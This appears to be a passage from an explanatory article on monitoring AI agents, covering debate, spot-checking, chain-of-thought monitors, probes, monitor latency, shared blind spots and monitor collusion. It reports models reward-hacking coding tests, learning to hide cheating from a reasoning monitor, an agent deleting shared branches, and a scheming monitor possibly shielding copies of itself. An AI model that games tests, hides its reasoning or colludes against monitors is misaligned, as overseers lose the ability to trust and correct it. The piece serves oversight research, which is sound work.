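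For an operator worried about compute, a bigger problem is that debate reduces the judge's work but not the total. The second model has to find the bad step, which can take about as much work as producing the steps. The 2023 paper proposes that, after training, the operator trusts the first model's output unless the second objects, with no human involved. The second model is then the monitor, and its compute ratio is around 100%.

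### Why harm is a bad fit for cheap checking

Debate also needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which is arguing honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this requirement unrealistic and look for protocols with a single untrusted model in *How to Avoid Debate*. They find some for robust computations, where the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers or database lookups behind it are wrong.

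Robustness makes spot-checking possible. Suppose a result stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong. If the result is wrong, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. For a fragile computation, where one wrong answer can change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for all computations.

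A single harmful command among 100,000 changes the answer to "Did this agent do anything harmful?" from no to yes, but checking 300 commands at random would find it only 0.3% of the time. Random audits work against repeated misbehaviour because the chance of finding at least one harmful command rises with the number of harmful commands.

Open-ended harm also breaks other assumptions behind the theorems for debate. The theorems cover work that a person could verify by reading all of it, given enough time. When an agent deletes shared branches after a vague request, whether the deletion was acceptable depends on what the user meant, which may not be written down anywhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the human judge is consistently wrong about some questions. A dishonest model may be able to produce an argument whose flaw takes far longer to find than the argument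 took to write.

The theory is more useful for narrower claims. An operator can require an agent to supply evidence that is easy to check, such as a test that fails before a bug fix and passes after it, or a list of every outside address it contacted, which the operator can compare with network logs. This evidence doesn't establish that the session was harmless, but it leaves the monitor less to check.

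### Weaker monitors that read the reasoning

The best-known case of a weak monitor keeping up with a strong model depended on access to the strong model's reasoning. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used GPT-4o to watch a reasoning model during training. The monitored model was from the same family as o3-mini and better at hard reasoning tasks, so it was much more capable than its monitor. It had learned to cheat on coding tasks by making the program exit before all the tests had run, or by raising an error that caused the tests to be skipped.

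| What GPT-4o saw | Caught early exits | Caught skipped tests | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The model's reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The model often stated its plan to cheat in plain words, so the monitor hardly had to understand the code. These cheats were crude, and the researchers could measure the catch rates only because a simple text search later found every instance. The monitor was more valuable for rarer cheats that nobody had written a search for, but its catch rate on those is unknown.

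Baker and colleagues also found that this advantage is easy to destroy. When they trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model, in order to leave the model's reasoning alone.

Later work is mixed on whether the reasoning of stronger models remains as easy to monitor. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that, among models of up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones depend more consistently on their written steps when a problem is too long to solve internally. On easier problems, they may reach the answer regardless of what they write. As models improve, they will be able to solve more tasks internally, perhaps including some harmful ones. *Monitorability as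 a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between a model's capability and how well its reasoning can be monitored, and its direction varied with the model and the subject.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, give a reason not to rely on the text of a model's reasoning alone. They asked monitors to predict from this reasoning whether a model would refuse a harmful request, and found that the text was often misleading. One model called a request illegal, said it shouldn't answer, and then answered. On one set of requests, a linear probe on the model's activations identified refusals with an F1 of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. In a smaller comparison, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students. The monitored models had at most 32 billion parameters and had lost some of their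 safety training, so the text may be less misleading in commercial models.

### Effort, speed and coverage

A probe can also predict whether a model's answer will be harmful before the model finishes reasoning. In tests by Chan and colleagues, F1 rose steadily from about 50 when the probe was given none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 when it was given all of it. Reliable predictions required about half of the reasoning. Stopping the model at that point saves the remaining computation and prevents the harmful answer, but leads to more misclassifications than waiting for the full reasoning.

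Effort and speed conflict much more in a car. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies a driving model that produces ten plans a second, each with a sentence describing what the car is about to do. The paper's monitor uses one of several models to judge whether the planned path matches the sentence.

| Judge | Median time per plan | Share of plans one judge can check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
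| Jev 1.14, generates no text | 0.10 seconds | Nearly all | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 seconds | 1 in 38 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, run locally | 30.5 seconds | 1 in 305 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek judges a single plan better than Jev. It caught 81% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 7 of the 74 matching plans, while Jev caught 88% but wrongly flagged 22. However, Jev covers far more of the plans. If each mismatch lasted for only one plan, a single DeepSeek judge would catch about 2% of them and Jev about 86%. The true difference is probably smaller, because real mismatches may last longer and consecutive plans overlap.

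The operator could run 38 copies of DeepSeek to check every plan, but the extra hardware would do little to shorten the time each copy needs to write out its reasoning. Each verdict would still arrive 3.75 seconds late, by which time a car doing 36 kilometres an hour would have travelled almost 40 metres. Slow monitors suit software agents better, because a software agent can usually wait a few seconds before an irreversible command.

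The monitor improved most when the researchers gave it better information. At first the judges received only the car's raw coordinates, and they often misclassified a bend in the road as a lane change. When they also received the car's position relative to the lane, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.71 for the small Qwen model and from 0.61 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 5.5. The small model with lane positions therefore scored higher than the much stronger model without them. All four judges improved, but the test had only 100 plans, and the researchers also adapted the instructions to the new information.

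### Should the strongest model be the monitor?

The strongest available model should catch more when used as a monitor. In all four games that Engels and colleagues studied, Guards improved with general ability, although only slightly in Backdoor Code. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at reviewing Codex's requests, and it uses its most capable models to watch its own coding agents. But such a monitor is often the same model as the one it watches. If that model can't recognise a certain kind of harm, neither can its monitor, and if the model were scheming, the monitor might deliberately not report a copy of itself.

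*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models share blind spots. Nine language models judged other models' answers, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

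A model can also be too lenient about its own actions without intending to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had just acted. Models tended to rate the same action as safer in the follow-up. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code there when it followed an attacker's planted instructions. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help.

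This bias comes mainly from the layout of the conversation. Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect by itself. An operator can therefore use the same model as a monitor and avoid most of the bias by showing it the actions in a new conversation. That wouldn't stop deliberate collusion, since a scheming model might recognise its own work in a new conversation too, and it wouldn't give the monitor knowledge that the monitored model lacks.

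A common response to both worries is to have several monitors check each case, some of them older models. OpenAI does this for its internal coding agents. Its researchers have mostly seen models that are too eager to finish a task, and they haven't found scheming, so for now a strong monitor's better detection probably matters more than the risk of collusion. Including an older monitor is a hedge in case models do start scheming.

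It is doubtful that a mixed panel also catches more in ordinary cases. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) describes an experiment by Koran and colleagues with twelve monitors, all built from GPT-4.1-mini. Almost 95% of the varied panels of five beat a single GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. But the monitors differed only in their prompts and fine-tuning, and panels of five didn't consistently beat the much stronger GPT-5.1.

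Jha tested 24 open models from nine families on code with hidden sabotage, most of it written by a stronger model. Each model's score was its average catch rate at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.80, where a random monitor would get 0.05. Model size predicted scores poorly, since a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.17 and a 27-billion-parameter one scored 0.80. Combining monitors helped less when the monitors were better, and choosing panels for low agreement never beat using the best single monitor. Monitors from different families did no better together than monitors from the same family.

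Jha found that better monitors also agreed with one another more, mainly because they were all finding the real sabotage. The agreement that came from shared errors didn't grow with skill, although Jha's estimate of it was unstable. Goel and colleagues warn that models converge as they improve, but they used general-knowledge questions and a different measure of similarity, so the two results don't directly conflict. An operator who sees two strong monitors agree can't tell from that alone whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

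None of Jha's monitors had any reason to collude, so the experiment doesn't test the main purpose of an older monitor, which is to catch harmful actions that the strongest model deliberately ignores. Suppose the strongest model catches 90% of harmful actions and an older one catches 70%, and either can raise an alarm. If the strongest model deliberately raises no alarms, the older one still catches 70%. Running the older monitor takes extra compute, and not always a small amount, because newer models can need less compute than the ones they replace. Using both monitors also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the pair can flag up to 2%.

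The older model also has to be different enough from the strongest model. A small model trained to imitate the strongest one could inherit its faults, including any tendency to collude, so it would be a poor hedge however little compute it used.
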